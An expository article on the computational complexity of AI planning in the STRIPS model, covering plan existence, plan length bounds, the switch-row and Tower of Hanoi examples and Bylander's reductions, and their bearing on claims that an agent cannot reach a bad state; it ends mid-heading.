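# Computational complexity of AI planning and the limits it sets on agents' plans

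## Planning problems, actions and complexity classes

Automated planning is the part of computer science that studies how to find a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Its complexity theory studies how hard that task can get and how the difficulty changes when the actions must take a simpler form. This matters in practice when someone gives an agent a list of permitted actions (open a door, move a box, copy a file) and wants to know what plans the agent can make from them. Reading the list is not enough to find out, because every action can look harmless even though some sequence of two hundred of them ends in a state that nobody wanted. Whether such a sequence exists depends on which actions enable or undo others.

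### Actions in the STRIPS language

Nearly all the results use the notation for actions from *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) or a close variant of it. *STRIPS* described a planner, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, for a robot that moved about and pushed boxes. The planner represented states as sets of logical formulas, so it had to call a theorem prover to find out what followed from them. Complexity theorists mostly use a simpler version, which Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, defined roughly as follows.

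A planning problem has a finite list of facts, such as "block C is on block A". A state is the set of facts that are true, and all other facts are false. An action has preconditions, which are facts that must be true (positive preconditions) or false (negative ones) before the agent can apply it, and effects, which are facts that the action makes true or false. The goal lists which facts must be true and which must be false at the end. A plan is any sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a state satisfying the goal. The original papers call an action an "operator". Bylander also calls an effect a "postcondition", while Fikes and Nilsson use an add list for facts that become true and a delete list for facts that stop being true.

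Bylander's worked example comes from the blocks world, a toy domain in which an agent moves one block at a time and can only move a block with nothing on top of it. Block C sits on A, while A and B sit on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. This is the action that moves C from A to the table:

- Preconditions: clear(C), on(C, A)
- Makes true: on(C, Table), clear(A)
- Makes false: on(C, A)

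For any action a and any state S that meets its preconditions, the new state is

Result(S, a) = (S ∪ add(a)) \ del(a)

where add(a) holds the facts that a makes true and del(a) the facts that it makes false. If S does not meet the preconditions, Bylander lets the action go through without any effect; other authors forbid it. The choice makes no difference to which states the agent can reach.

An agent can solve the puzzle in three actions by moving C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B. If it starts by putting B on C, it achieves half of the goal but leaves A under two blocks, so it must take B off again.

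The action above has no line for block B, although B stays where it was. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970), a technical note that preceded the published paper, lists only the relations that an action affects and assumes that all others stay the same. An earlier system needed an explicit axiom for everything that an action left unchanged. The convention keeps descriptions short, but if whoever writes a description forgets a side effect, it will be missing from the model and no analysis of the model will reveal it.

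### Schemas and ground actions

People usually write actions as schemas, with parameters in place of particular objects, rather than writing out each action. For example, Fikes and Nilsson's push(k, m, n) describes pushing object k from place m to place n. It requires the robot and the object to be at m, and it puts both at n. Substituting particular objects for the parameters gives ground actions, and Bylander's results are about these.

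A planning problem with b blocks has b facts of the form clear(x) and b² of the form on(x, y), because each block can be on any of the b − 1 others or on the table. The total is b² + b facts. There are b(b − 1) actions that move a block from another block to the table, b(b − 1) that move a block from the table onto another block, and b(b − 1)(b − 2) that move a block from one block to another, for a total of b³ − b². Three blocks give 12 facts and 18 actions. Ten blocks give 110 facts and 900 actions, which any computer can list immediately, although ten blocks can be arranged in about 59 million ways.

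The number of ground actions grows much faster in other domains. *Introduction to AI Planning*, a set of lecture notes by Aiello and Georgievski (2024), gives the example of a single schema for loading a container onto a truck at some location. With 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations, it yields 45 million ground actions. In general, a schema with v parameters, each ranging over c objects, has up to cᵛ ground actions. That number is manageable in principle if v is fixed, but it grows exponentially if v can grow with the problem. Bylander therefore extends his results to schemas only under certain conditions, including a constant number of variables in each schema and a polynomial number of values for each variable. A one-line permission for an agent to send any file to any address likewise allows as many ground actions as there are pairs of files and addresses.

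### Worst cases, reductions and completeness

Complexity theorists measure how hard a problem is by counting the steps or memory an algorithm needs as its input grows, using the hardest input of each size. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input size n, such as n³, and a problem with such an algorithm is by convention called tractable. An exponential count such as 2ⁿ doubles every time n increases by one. At n = 100, n³ is a million and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. These counts apply to the hardest inputs, and most inputs may be far easier.

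The input to a planning problem is a description of the facts, the actions, the initial state and the goal. This description defines a graph with a node for each state and an arrow for each action that leads from one state to another. A plan is a path through the graph from the initial state to the goal, and standard algorithms can find one in time roughly proportional to the size of the graph. But the graph isn't part of the input, and n facts allow up to 2ⁿ states. Most of the difficulty of planning comes from the graph being so much larger than its description.

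The theory mostly deals with yes-or-no questions. Plan existence is the question of whether any plan achieves the goal, and bounded plan existence is the question of whether a plan of at most k actions does. Bylander calls these PLANSAT and PLANMIN. Theorists compare such problems using reductions. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time translation of every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. Any fast method for B then gives a fast method for A, so B is at least as hard as A.

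Grounding the blocks world was a reduction of this kind, from blocks-world puzzles to STRIPS planning. It shows that STRIPS planning is at least as hard as the blocks world, but not that the blocks world is as hard as STRIPS planning. The direction is easy to get backwards, and an argument that an agent's planning problem is hard fails if it reduces that problem to a known hard problem instead of reducing the hard problem to it.

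A problem is hard for a class of problems if every member of the class reduces to it. It is complete for the class if it is also a member, which makes it one of the hardest members. Hardness in this sense is a property of the problem, whatever method the agent uses. Bylander points out that his results hold for reactive, hierarchical and case-based planners. They hold even if the planner has no explicit list of actions and can only call a function that computes what an action would do.

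### The classes

P is the class of yes-or-no questions that some algorithm can answer in polynomial time. Finding a route on a map that is given in full is in P. Checking a finished plan is also in P, because an algorithm can go through the actions in order, confirm that each action's preconditions hold, and check that the goal holds at the end.

NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) illustrates this with Sudoku, where filling in the grid may take a long time but checking a full grid is quick. The NP-complete problem that planning theorists use most is 3SAT. Its input is a list of clauses, each joining at most three true-or-false variables (or their negations) with "or", and the question is whether some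 choice of values makes every clause true. In planning, the natural short proof is the plan itself, so plan existence is in NP whenever the shortest plans are guaranteed to have polynomial length.

If a plan is not guaranteed to be short, it may be too long to write down, and the relevant class is usually PSPACE, the problems that an algorithm can solve with polynomial memory and no time limit. Bylander proved that plan existence for propositional STRIPS is PSPACE-complete. Polynomial memory is enough because each state needs at most one bit per fact, however long the plan is.

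EXPTIME contains the problems solvable in exponential time. The usual example is deciding whether the player to move can force a win in chess on an n-by-n board, with no limit on the length of games. A fixed list of moves is not enough to show this, because the player must respond to the opponent's moves. Planning against chance or an adversary leads to the same class for much the same reason.

EXPSPACE is the class of problems that can be solved with exponential memory. Planning reaches this class when actions are described by schemas, and both the schemas and the facts may take any number of parameters. The number of ground facts can then be exponential in the length of the description, so storing even one state can take exponential memory.

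Some problems lie outside all of these classes because they are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers them correctly on every input. The classic example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops. Planning can be undecidable too. Bylander recounts that David Chapman proved this for the language of his planner TWEAK, in which an action can in effect create new objects, and that Kutluhan Erol and colleagues then traced the undecidability to an infinite supply of constants. Aiello and Georgievski add that with function symbols, which let a description build ever longer names for new objects, plan existence may still be semidecidable, meaning that an algorithm will halt if there is a plan but may run forever if there is none. Such an algorithm may therefore never confirm that an agent has no plan leading to a bad state.

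### Which separations are proved

The classes sit inside one another:

P ⊆ NP ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXPTIME ⊆ EXPSPACE

NP lies inside PSPACE because an algorithm can try every short proof in turn, reusing the same memory. PSPACE lies inside EXPTIME because polynomial memory has only exponentially many configurations, and a computation that repeats one will never finish. EXPTIME lies inside EXPSPACE because an algorithm that runs for exponential time can fill at most exponential memory.

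For most of these inclusions, nobody knows whether they are strict. The time and space hierarchy theorems show that enough extra time or memory always makes more problems solvable, and they imply that P differs from EXPTIME and that PSPACE differs from EXPSPACE. At least one of the three inclusions from P to EXPTIME must therefore be strict, but nobody has proved which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes the claim that P differs from NP as often regarded as the most fundamental conjecture in theoretical computer science. Bylander noted that even the weaker claim that P differs from PSPACE was unproved, and no proof has become established since.

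An EXPTIME-complete planning problem provably has no polynomial-time algorithm, and an undecidable one has no algorithm at all. NP-complete and PSPACE-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm if the conjectures P ≠ NP and P ≠ PSPACE, respectively, are true.

Most experts expect P and NP to differ. On 24 November 2026, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson said he was 96% confident of this (Aaronson (2026), *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*). He had dropped from 97% to 95% after what he takes to be a refutation, by OpenAI and Anthropic, of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This hypothesis holds that 3SAT with n variables needs time of at least 2ᶜⁿ for some fixed c above zero. If it is false, algorithms can beat every such rate, though they may still be far slower than polynomial time. He went back up a point when both companies released proofs of an algebraic analogue of the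 conjecture that P differs from NP. A proof checker had passed Anthropic's version, but NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that, according to the company's documentation, no human mathematician had checked it.

The claim relevant to planning, that P differs from PSPACE, is at least as likely as the claim that P differs from NP, to which Aaronson gives 96%. NP lies inside PSPACE, so if P differs from NP, it also differs from PSPACE.

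### What the classical model assumes

The definitions above make many assumptions about the world, and planning researchers call planning under these assumptions classical. Aiello and Georgievski list seven. Three are about form. A plan either satisfies the goal or does not, it is an ordered sequence, and time has no explicit representation. The other four are more often false of a real agent. The agent knows the initial state completely. Its actions are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. Only the agent's own actions change the world, which rules out changes by other agents, by users who tidy up, or by a second copy of the same agent working on the same files. The set of states is finite, which in the STRIPS language follows from the finite list of facts.

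A plan can be a simple list of actions only because the agent knows its starting state, knows what each action will do and meets no interference, so it never needs to check anything partway through. Without those assumptions, a plan may need branches ("if the door is locked, fetch the key"), and the problem usually moves into a harder complexity class. Because the state space is finite, an exhaustive search always ends, so an algorithm can always establish when no plan exists, although this may take an extremely long time.

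The list omits the assumption that operators accurately describe the agent's actions. Fikes and Nilsson distinguished the operator, which the planner applies to its model of the world, from the action routine, which moves the robot when executed. Theorems about plans cover only the operators. If a routine for copying a file also overwrites any existing file with the same name, and the operator's description omits this, the agent can destroy files by executing a plan that destroys none in the model.

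## Choosing what to bound: reach, plan length or search effort

A claim that an agent's plans are bounded may refer to its reach, its plan length or its search effort. Reach is the set of states that the agent's permitted actions can produce. Plan length is usually the number of actions in the shortest plan for some goal. Search effort is the computation needed to find a plan. These can differ enormously for the same agent, so a proof about one may be no evidence for a claim about another.

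An agent that can flip any of twenty switches at any time can reach 2²⁰ states, a little over a million. But no goal takes more than twenty flips, and the agent can find a plan just by comparing each switch's position with the one the goal requires.

A small reach limits both plan length and search effort. If the agent can reach only R states, its shortest plans have at most R − 1 actions, and a breadth-first search, which explores states in order of their distance from the start, finds them after expanding each state at most once. This assumes that the effects of a single action are easy to compute, as they are in STRIPS.

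For safety, the number of states an agent can reach matters much less than which states they are. Suppose an agent can flip twenty switches but not a twenty-first, which is off. It can reach about a million states, but none in which the twenty-first switch is on. An agent that can reach only two states is still dangerous if one of them is disastrous.

### Why a shortest plan has fewer than 2ⁿ actions

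A problem with n facts has 2ⁿ states. A plan with L actions passes through L + 1 states, counting the initial one, so a plan with 2ⁿ or more actions must visit some state twice. Deleting the actions between the two visits leaves a plan that still works, because the later actions start from the same state as before and, in the classical model, the result of an action depends only on the state. Repeating the cut until no state recurs leaves a plan for the same goal with at most 2ⁿ − 1 actions. If only R states are reachable, the same argument gives a limit of R − 1 actions.

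Bylander used the bound to show that plan existence needs only polynomial memory. To check whether at most N actions can lead from one state to another, his algorithm tries every state as a midpoint and repeats the check on each half with N/2 actions. With n facts, N starts at 2ⁿ and reaches 1 after n halvings, so the algorithm never stores more than about n midpoints at once. For 20 facts, that is about 20 states, even though the plan may pass through a million. The algorithm can be very slow, since it may have to try every midpoint at every level.

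The bound of 2ⁿ − 1 actions applies only to shortest plans. An agent can act for longer, for example by flipping one switch back and forth indefinitely. A search for a plan that reaches a given state can stop once it has ruled out every plan with fewer than 2ⁿ actions, because if none of those reaches the state, no plan does.

### The switch row

Even when a problem has very few actions, its shortest plan can be as long as this bound. *Complexity Results for SAS+ Planning* (Bäckström and Nebel, 1995) gives an example equivalent to a row of n switches, all off at the start. The agent can flip switch 1 at any time. It can flip a later switch only if the one just before it is on and all the ones before that are off. The goal is to have the last switch on and all the others off.

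For three switches, with switch 1 written on the right and 1 standing for "on", the plan starts from 000 and goes as follows.

| Move | Switch flipped | Why the agent can flip it | New state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | always free | 001 |
| 2 | 2 | switch 1 is on | 011 |
| 3 | 1 | always free | 010 |
| 4 | 3 | switch 2 is on, switch 1 is off | 110 |
| 5 | 1 | always free | 111 |
| 6 | 2 | switch 1 is on | 101 |
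| 7 | 1 | always free | 100 |

The agent can only move towards the goal or turn back. It can always flip switch 1, and the only other switch it can flip is the one after the lowest-numbered switch that is on. Most states therefore allow two flips, one of which undoes the previous flip. Only the initial state and the goal allow a single flip, because no switch is on in the initial state, and in the goal the lowest-numbered switch that is on is also the last in the row.

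To work out the length of the walk, call it L(n). Before the agent can flip switch n, it must turn on switch n − 1 and have all earlier ones off. This is the same puzzle with one switch fewer, so it takes L(n − 1) flips. Then comes the flip of switch n itself. After that the agent must turn switch n − 1 off again, which it does by retracing its L(n − 1) flips in reverse order. (It can retrace them because the rule for flipping a switch does not depend on that switch's own position.) Hence

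L(n) = 2L(n − 1) + 1, with L(1) = 1,

which gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and in general 2ⁿ − 1. The plan never flips the same switch twice running, so it never turns back, and it passes through 2ⁿ different states. No other states exist. The whole state space is therefore a single path with the initial state at one end and the goal at the other.

Bäckström and Nebel note that the states come in the order of a Gray code, an ordering of binary numbers in which neighbours differ in one digit. The Chinese Rings, an old metal puzzle, follow the same rule. *An Exploration of Sequence A000975* (2016) describes the same path of 2ⁿ − 1 moves for that puzzle. The usual solution, between all rings off and all rings on, covers about two thirds of the path.

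With 20 switches, the plan has 1,048,575 actions and takes about 12 days at one action a second. With 40 switches, it takes about 35,000 years. Yet the 40-switch problem has only 80 permitted actions (one to turn each switch on and one to turn it off), with 1,560 preconditions in total. The agent doesn't have to search for the plan, because it flips switch 1 on every odd-numbered move, and on every even-numbered move it flips the only other switch it can.

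The later switches in the row have many preconditions each, and simpler actions may not allow such long plans. In *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1*, Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) studied lists in which every action has one precondition and one effect. They used a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true, to find how long the shortest plan can get for any such list. The maximum is 29 actions for five facts and 39 for six, compared with general bounds of 31 and 63. For seven facts, where the bound is 127, they found a shortest plan of 50 actions but could not rule out longer ones. The widening gap fits their suspicion that the length of these plans grows only polynomially with the number of facts. However, so few small cases can't establish a growth rate, and they regard the question as open.

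### The Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi is the best-known puzzle with exponentially long plans. It has n discs of different sizes and three pegs. The agent must move all the discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a disc on a smaller one. As a planning problem, this needs 3n facts of the form "disc d is on peg p". The agent can move disc d from one peg to another only if no smaller disc is on either peg.

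The recurrence is the same as for the switch row. The agent moves the n − 1 smaller discs out of the way, moves the largest disc, and then moves the smaller ones back on top of it, so the shortest plan again has 2ⁿ − 1 actions. The order of the actions is also the same. *Loopless Gray Code Enumeration and the Tower of Bucharest* (2016) explains that the sequence of digits that change in the Gray code (1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1 and so on) is also the sequence of discs that the agent has to move.

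The Tower of Hanoi's state space is quite different from the switch row's, though. Each disc can be on any of three pegs, so there are 3ⁿ states, which *Shortest paths in the Tower of Hanoi graph and finite automata* labels with strings of n symbols, one for each disc's peg. The shortest solution passes through only 2ⁿ of these states, according to *Fibonacci-like sequences for variants of the tower of Hanoi* (2022). The smallest disc can always move to either of two pegs, so an agent can take wrong turns that don't exist in the switch row.

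The puzzle also shows how loose the general bound can be. Describing three discs takes nine facts, so the bound is 2⁹ − 1 = 511 actions. The agent can reach only 27 arrangements, which lowers the bound to 26, and the shortest plan has 7 actions.

In the Towers of Hanoi, the shortest plan for 64 discs has 2⁶⁴ − 1 moves, or about 18 quintillion. Erol, Nau and Subrahmanian (1995), in *Complexity, decidability and undecidability results for domain-independent planning*, use the puzzle to show that finding a plan's length can be easier than producing the plan. Computing the length takes low-order polynomial time, while producing the plan takes exponential time.

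### Short plans that are hard to find

In other problems, the plans are short but choosing between them is hard. Suppose an agent must unlock six rooms and can pick up any of three keys. Key A opens rooms 1, 2, 3 and 4, key B opens rooms 1, 2 and 5, and key C opens rooms 3, 4 and 6. Picking up a key takes one action, as does unlocking a room. An agent that starts with the key that opens the most rooms takes A, but still needs B for room 5 and C for room 6, so it finishes in nine actions. The shortest plan uses only B and C and takes eight.

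With three keys, the agent can try all eight selections. With 40 keys there are about 1.1 trillion, roughly the number of flips needed for a row of 40 switches. This time, however, only the search grows exponentially. For 50 rooms, no sensible plan has more than 90 actions.

Jonsson and Bäckström, in *Tractable Plan Existence Does Not Imply Tractable Plan Generation*, used this construction to prove that bounded plan existence can be NP-hard even for very simple actions. They started from Minimum Cover, an NP-complete problem that asks whether K of the given sets together include every element of a larger set. Each set becomes a key and each element a room. K sets cover all the elements exactly when a plan whose length is K plus the number of rooms can unlock every room. Good software could probably handle 40 keys, because it can rule out large groups of selections at once, but no known method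 runs in polynomial time in the worst case as the number of keys grows.

Finding some plan for the rooms is easy, since the agent can pick up every key. Bylander's translation of 3SAT into planning doesn't allow a similar strategy. For each variable, one action chooses "true" and another chooses "false", and the agent can take only one of them. Once it has chosen a value that satisfies a clause, another action can mark that clause as satisfied. The goal is to mark every clause. No action makes a fact false once it is true, so the agent can't undo a wrong choice. With m variables and c clauses, m + c actions are enough if a plan exists, but deciding whether one exists is NP-complete.

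### Easy existence, hard generation

Jonsson and Bäckström showed that for a class of problems they call 3S, which includes the switch row, an algorithm can quickly establish that a plan exists, but no algorithm can always produce the plan quickly. In this class, every action changes a single fact, and the dependencies between facts never form a cycle. Each fact must also meet one of three conditions, for example that the agent can make it true and make it false under the same preconditions.

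Their algorithm for plan existence removes one fact at a time, always choosing one that depends on no other remaining fact. If the fact can never change, it must already have the value the goal requires, or the answer is no. In that case the algorithm also discards any action that needs the other value. In the switch row, it begins with switch 1. The agent can set this switch either way at any time, so it can never block a plan, and the algorithm removes it from every precondition. Switch 2 then depends on no remaining switch, so the algorithm removes it too, and so on down the row. After n removals no switches remain, and the answer is yes.

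To turn this reasoning into a plan, we put the switches back. With switch 1 left out, a plan for three switches flips 2, 3, 2. Switch 1 is in the wrong position before each of these flips and again at the end, so it must be flipped each time, and the full plan is 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1. Each switch we put back doubles the plan's length and adds one action. The algorithm answers yes after n removals without writing out the 2ⁿ − 1 flips.

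Plan generation in this class is therefore intractable whether or not P equals NP, because listing exponentially many actions takes exponential time. This argument does not apply to a planner that may abbreviate repeated sequences. Edelkamp and colleagues caution that exponentially long plans do not prove that plan existence lies outside NP, because a "yes" answer may have some short proof other than the plan itself.

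Jonsson and Bäckström also gave a planner for the class that runs in time polynomial in the size of the problem plus the length of the plan it produces. It can often output the first actions before it works out the rest, so an agent could start acting at once. But it may produce an exponentially long plan even when a short one exists.

They concluded that researchers should pay more attention to generating plans, since people who use planners want a plan, not just to know that one exists. But someone who wants to keep an agent out of a certain state only needs to know whether a plan for reaching it exists. For problems in this class, they can find this out in polynomial time, however many actions the plan would take.

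How often such long plans turn up in practice is less clear. Jonsson and Bäckström expected problems from industry to have plans of reasonable length, and thought the only natural exceptions were puzzles like the Tower of Hanoi, which people design to have long solutions. They did not test this judgement against a collection of real problems.

### Separating long plans from hard choices

Knowing that a planning problem is PSPACE-complete is not enough to tell whether its hard cases involve very long plans of simple actions or short plans of very powerful ones. In *All PSPACE-complete Planning Problems are Equal* (2011), Bäckström and Jonsson proved that plan existence is PSPACE-complete both when an algorithm can check a single action in polynomial time and when checking a single action is itself as hard as any problem in PSPACE.

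To tell these apart, they changed how the input states the limit on plan length. A limit of 1,048,575 normally takes up 20 binary digits, but they wrote it in unary, as a string of 1,048,575 ones. Because theorists measure running time against the size of the input, an algorithm can then take time proportional to the length of the plan and still count as fast. Theorists usually avoid this technique, called padding, because it makes problems look easier than they are. Here, padding served to remove any difficulty that comes from plan length alone.

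When actions are easy to check, padding lowers the complexity of bounded plan existence from PSPACE-complete to NP-complete, because the plan is now no longer than the input and can serve as its own short proof. The difficulty of choosing remains, as in the keys example. The switch row doesn't have this difficulty, because following its simple rule takes time roughly proportional to the size of the padded input. If checking a single action is already NP-complete, as it typically is when actions have timing constraints, the padded problem is one level above NP in a series of classes that theorists believe to be increasingly hard. Bäckström and Jonsson suggest using the padded result for moderately long plans and the ordinary one for very long plans.

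### Which quantity a claim needs

Suppose that turning on switch 40 in the row opens a valve, whatever the positions of the other switches. The safety claim "the agent can never open the valve" is about reach, and it is false because the valve opens halfway along the path, after 2³⁹ flips. The claim is false however long that plan is and however hard it is to find. To make it true, someone would have to change the permitted actions so that no sequence of them turns switch 40 on.

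"The agent won't open the valve this year" is a claim about time, so it depends on the length of the shortest plan. If that plan has 2³⁹ flips, the claim is safe at one flip a second, when the plan takes about 17,400 years, but not at a million flips a second, when it takes just over six days. Supporting such a claim requires a proof that every plan has at least a certain number of actions. The general bound of 2ⁿ − 1 doesn't provide this, because it is only an upper limit on the length of the shortest plan. If some actions take much longer than others, counting actions isn't enough, and the relevant problem is to find a minimum-cost plan, with time as the cost. *Time and Space Bounds for Planning* treats finding any plan, a shortest plan and a minimum-cost plan as separate problems, all three PSPACE-complete in general.

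A bound on search effort supports only claims about ability, such as "the agent could not work out how to open the valve". That claim is plainly false for the switch row. It would be more plausible if opening the valve required solving a large 3SAT problem, but NP-completeness still would not establish it, because it does not show that the particular problem this agent faces is hard. The agent might also find the plan by luck or get it from someone who already has it, and the difficulty of finding a 90-action plan does not make it harder to carry out.

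## Restricting the form of single actions

The easiest restrictions to enforce apply to one action at a time. For example, a rule might allow each action at most two preconditions, or forbid effects that make facts false. Anyone can check such a rule by reading the list of actions once, without working out how the actions combine. Bylander studied which rules of this kind make planning easier and found that very few do.

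The table gives his main results for problems with n facts. "Add-only" actions never make a fact false. *Limitations of Acyclic Causal Graphs for Planning* (Jonsson, Jonsson and Lööw, 2013) later settled the case of two preconditions and one effect.

| What each action may have | Plan existence | Bounded plan existence | How long a shortest plan can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | 2ⁿ − 1 |
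| Two positive preconditions, two effects | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | exponential |
| Any preconditions, one effect | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Two preconditions, one effect | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | exponential |
| One precondition, any effects | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | exponential |
| One precondition, one effect | NP-hard, in PSPACE | NP-hard, in PSPACE | unknown |
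| Any preconditions, add-only | NP-complete | NP-complete | at most n |
| Positive preconditions, one effect | P | NP-complete | at most 2n |
| Positive preconditions, add-only | P | NP-complete | at most n |
| No preconditions, any effects | P | NP-complete | at most the number of goals |
| One precondition, any effects, fixed number of goals | P | P | polynomial; at most n for one goal |

In several rows, finding a plan is easy but finding a shortest plan is not. The keys-and-rooms puzzle belongs to two of these rows because each of its actions has at most one positive precondition and makes a single fact true.

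The PSPACE-complete entries for bounded plan existence apply when the limit on plan length can be exponentially large. With a polynomial limit, the question is in NP, as in the padding result. *Planning Width Is Hard to Approximate Even Given the Unique Optimal Plan* (2026) points out that if a plan exists within such a limit, an algorithm can find the length of the shortest one by repeatedly halving the range of possible lengths. For plans of up to 1,000 actions, this takes about ten yes-or-no questions.

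### Simulating a computer with small actions

To prove that plan existence is PSPACE-complete, Bylander first had to show that polynomial memory is enough to solve it. For n facts, his halving search stores about n midpoints of n bits each, so its memory grows roughly with n². If several states satisfy the goal, it tries them one after another. The search is too slow to be a practical planner. For 20 facts, the midpoints take up only 400 bits, but the search may check single actions up to 2⁴²⁰ times, while a breadth-first search would expand about a million states.

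Helmert and Röger (2025) give a shorter argument in their lecture slides, *Planning and Optimization*. Their algorithm guesses one action at a time and stores only the current state and how much of the cost limit is left. By Savitch's theorem, any problem solvable in polynomial memory with lucky guesses is also solvable in polynomial memory without them. The standard proof of the theorem uses the same halving search.

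Bylander also had to show that every other problem in PSPACE reduces to planning. He used Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that is over one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of finitely many internal states. At each step it looks up its internal state and the symbol under the head in a fixed table, which gives the symbol to write, the direction to move the head and the next internal state. For every problem in PSPACE there is a Turing machine that solves it using a polynomial number of cells, so Bylander only had to translate such machines into planning problems.

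Bylander uses facts of the form in(i, x), for "cell i holds symbol x", and at(i, q), for "the head is at cell i and the machine is in state q". A third kind, do(i, q, x), marks a step that is under way. Suppose the table says that a machine in state q that reads x should write y, move right and go into state q′. Three actions carry out this step at cell i:

| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
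|---|---|---|---|
| Read | at(i, q), in(i, x) | do(i, q, x) | at(i, q) |
| Write | do(i, q, x), in(i, x) | in(i, y) | in(i, x) |
| Move | do(i, q, x), in(i, y) | at(i + 1, q′) | do(i, q, x) |

For example, a machine adding one to a binary number has reached cell 3 with a digit to carry. It finds a 1 there, so it must write 0 and carry the digit to cell 4. The Read action replaces at(3, carry) with do(3, carry, 1), Write replaces in(3, 1) with in(3, 0), and Move replaces do(3, carry, 1) with at(4, carry). A step that leaves the symbol unchanged doesn't need Write. When the machine stops in an accepting state, one more action makes the goal fact, "accept", true.

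At most one action applies at any point, so the agent can only follow the machine's steps. The agent can reach the goal exactly when the machine accepts its input. The translation is also small, with 4,301 facts and at most 9,000 actions for a machine with 100 cells, ten internal states and three symbols.

Even when each action has at most two preconditions, all positive, and at most two effects, an agent can carry out any computation that fits in its memory, including very long ones. For example, counting in binary from all zeros to all ones on m memory cells takes at least 2ᵐ − 1 steps, while the number of facts grows only in proportion to m.

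Helmert and Röger's version of the proof uses one action per step, with three preconditions and six effects. Splitting each action into three smaller ones makes the plan about three times as long and changes nothing else that matters. Limiting the size of single actions is therefore a weak restriction if the agent can store information between them, as the do facts allow.

Many ordinary actions need two effects. Moving a box makes it true that the box is in the new place and false that it is in the old one. Bylander thought that any interesting domain needs actions with several preconditions and both positive and negative effects. That requirement rules out most of the easy cases in the table.

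### One effect, or one precondition

Allowing only one effect per action doesn't make planning easier in general. Bylander's proof for this case replaces each of the three actions with a pair, one to make the new fact true and one to make the old fact false. To write a symbol, the agent first makes in(i, y) true while in(i, x) is still true, and then makes in(i, x) false. In between, the cell holds two symbols, so the actions need extra preconditions to stop the agent from doing anything else. The Read action also needs preconditions to ensure that no do fact is left over from the previous step in either neighbouring cell, so Bylander put no limit on the number of preconditions.

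The switch row shows the same thing without a Turing machine. Each action has one effect, but the shortest plan for 20 switches has 1,048,575 actions. The plan is this long because the preconditions conflict. Switch 1 must be on to flip switch 2 but off to flip switch 3. If flipping each later switch only required the one before it to be on, the agent could turn on all 20 switches in order and then turn off switches 19 to 1, for a total of 39 actions.

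Bylander's proof also covers actions with one precondition and many effects, even though such an action can't check both the machine's internal state and the symbol on the tape. The agent can act without checking the symbol, but a wrong action ruins the plan. The new Read action requires only at(i, q). Besides its usual effects, it makes in(i, z) false for every symbol z other than x. If cell i holds x, this extra effect changes nothing. If it holds another symbol, the cell ends up with no symbol.

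The agent can never repair that damage. Bylander modifies the machine so that it always finishes with a blank tape, and the goal lists the contents of every cell. The goal then has the same number of true facts as the initial state. Every action makes at most one fact true and at least one fact false, so an agent that loses an extra fact will always have too few true facts to reach the goal. Bylander had claimed in earlier papers that this restriction makes the problem NP-complete, and he corrected the mistake in 1994.

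The proof depends on having a long list of goals. With a single goal and at most one precondition per action, planning is easy because an algorithm can work backwards. The action that achieves the goal needs at most one fact to hold just before it, the action that achieves that fact also needs at most one, and so on back to something that is already true at the start. A shortest plan never achieves anything that was true initially and never achieves the same thing twice, so with 100 facts, the agent can reach a single goal within 100 actions or not at all.

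With g goals, the algorithm must track g conditions at once. There are 2ᵍ × C(n, g) sets of g conditions, where C(n, g) is the number of ways to choose g facts out of n. For 100 facts, this gives 19,800 sets for two goals and about 2.4 billion for five. The number of sets is polynomial in n for any fixed g. A breadth-first search through them also finds a shortest plan.

This row is useful for safety analysis, where the goal is the bad state and people often describe that state with a single fact, such as "the valve is open". If every action has at most one precondition, an algorithm can quickly determine whether the agent can ever open the valve, however many effects the actions have.

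### Add-only actions

If no action makes a fact false, every action in a shortest plan must make at least one new fact true, since the agent could otherwise leave that action out. A shortest plan therefore has at most n actions, so plan existence is in NP.

It is also NP-complete. Bylander's translation of 3SAT uses the facts T(i) and F(i), for "variable i is true" and "variable i is false", and C(j), for "clause j is satisfied". It needs four kinds of action:

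| Action | Precondition | Makes true |
|---|---|---|
| Choose "true" for variable i | F(i) is false | T(i) |
| Choose "false" for variable i | T(i) is false | F(i) |
| Satisfy clause j, which contains variable i | T(i) is true | C(j) |
| Satisfy clause j, which contains "not variable i" | F(i) is true | C(j) |

A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses becomes a problem with 600 facts and at most 1,400 actions. A shortest plan uses at most 500 of those actions, but there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to assign values to the variables.

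The difficulty comes from negative preconditions, which allow one choice to block another. If the actions in an add-only list have only positive preconditions, no action can block another, so an algorithm can apply every action it can until nothing new becomes true. This takes polynomial time and finds every fact the agent can ever make true.

The same procedure gives a cautious check for add-only lists with negative preconditions. Ignoring preconditions never reduces what the agent can achieve, so if "the valve is open" does not become true even with all negative preconditions removed, the agent can't open the valve. If it does become true, the check is inconclusive. In the 3SAT translation, for example, T(1) and F(1) would both become true, although the agent can actually make only one of them true.

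### First switch on, then switch off

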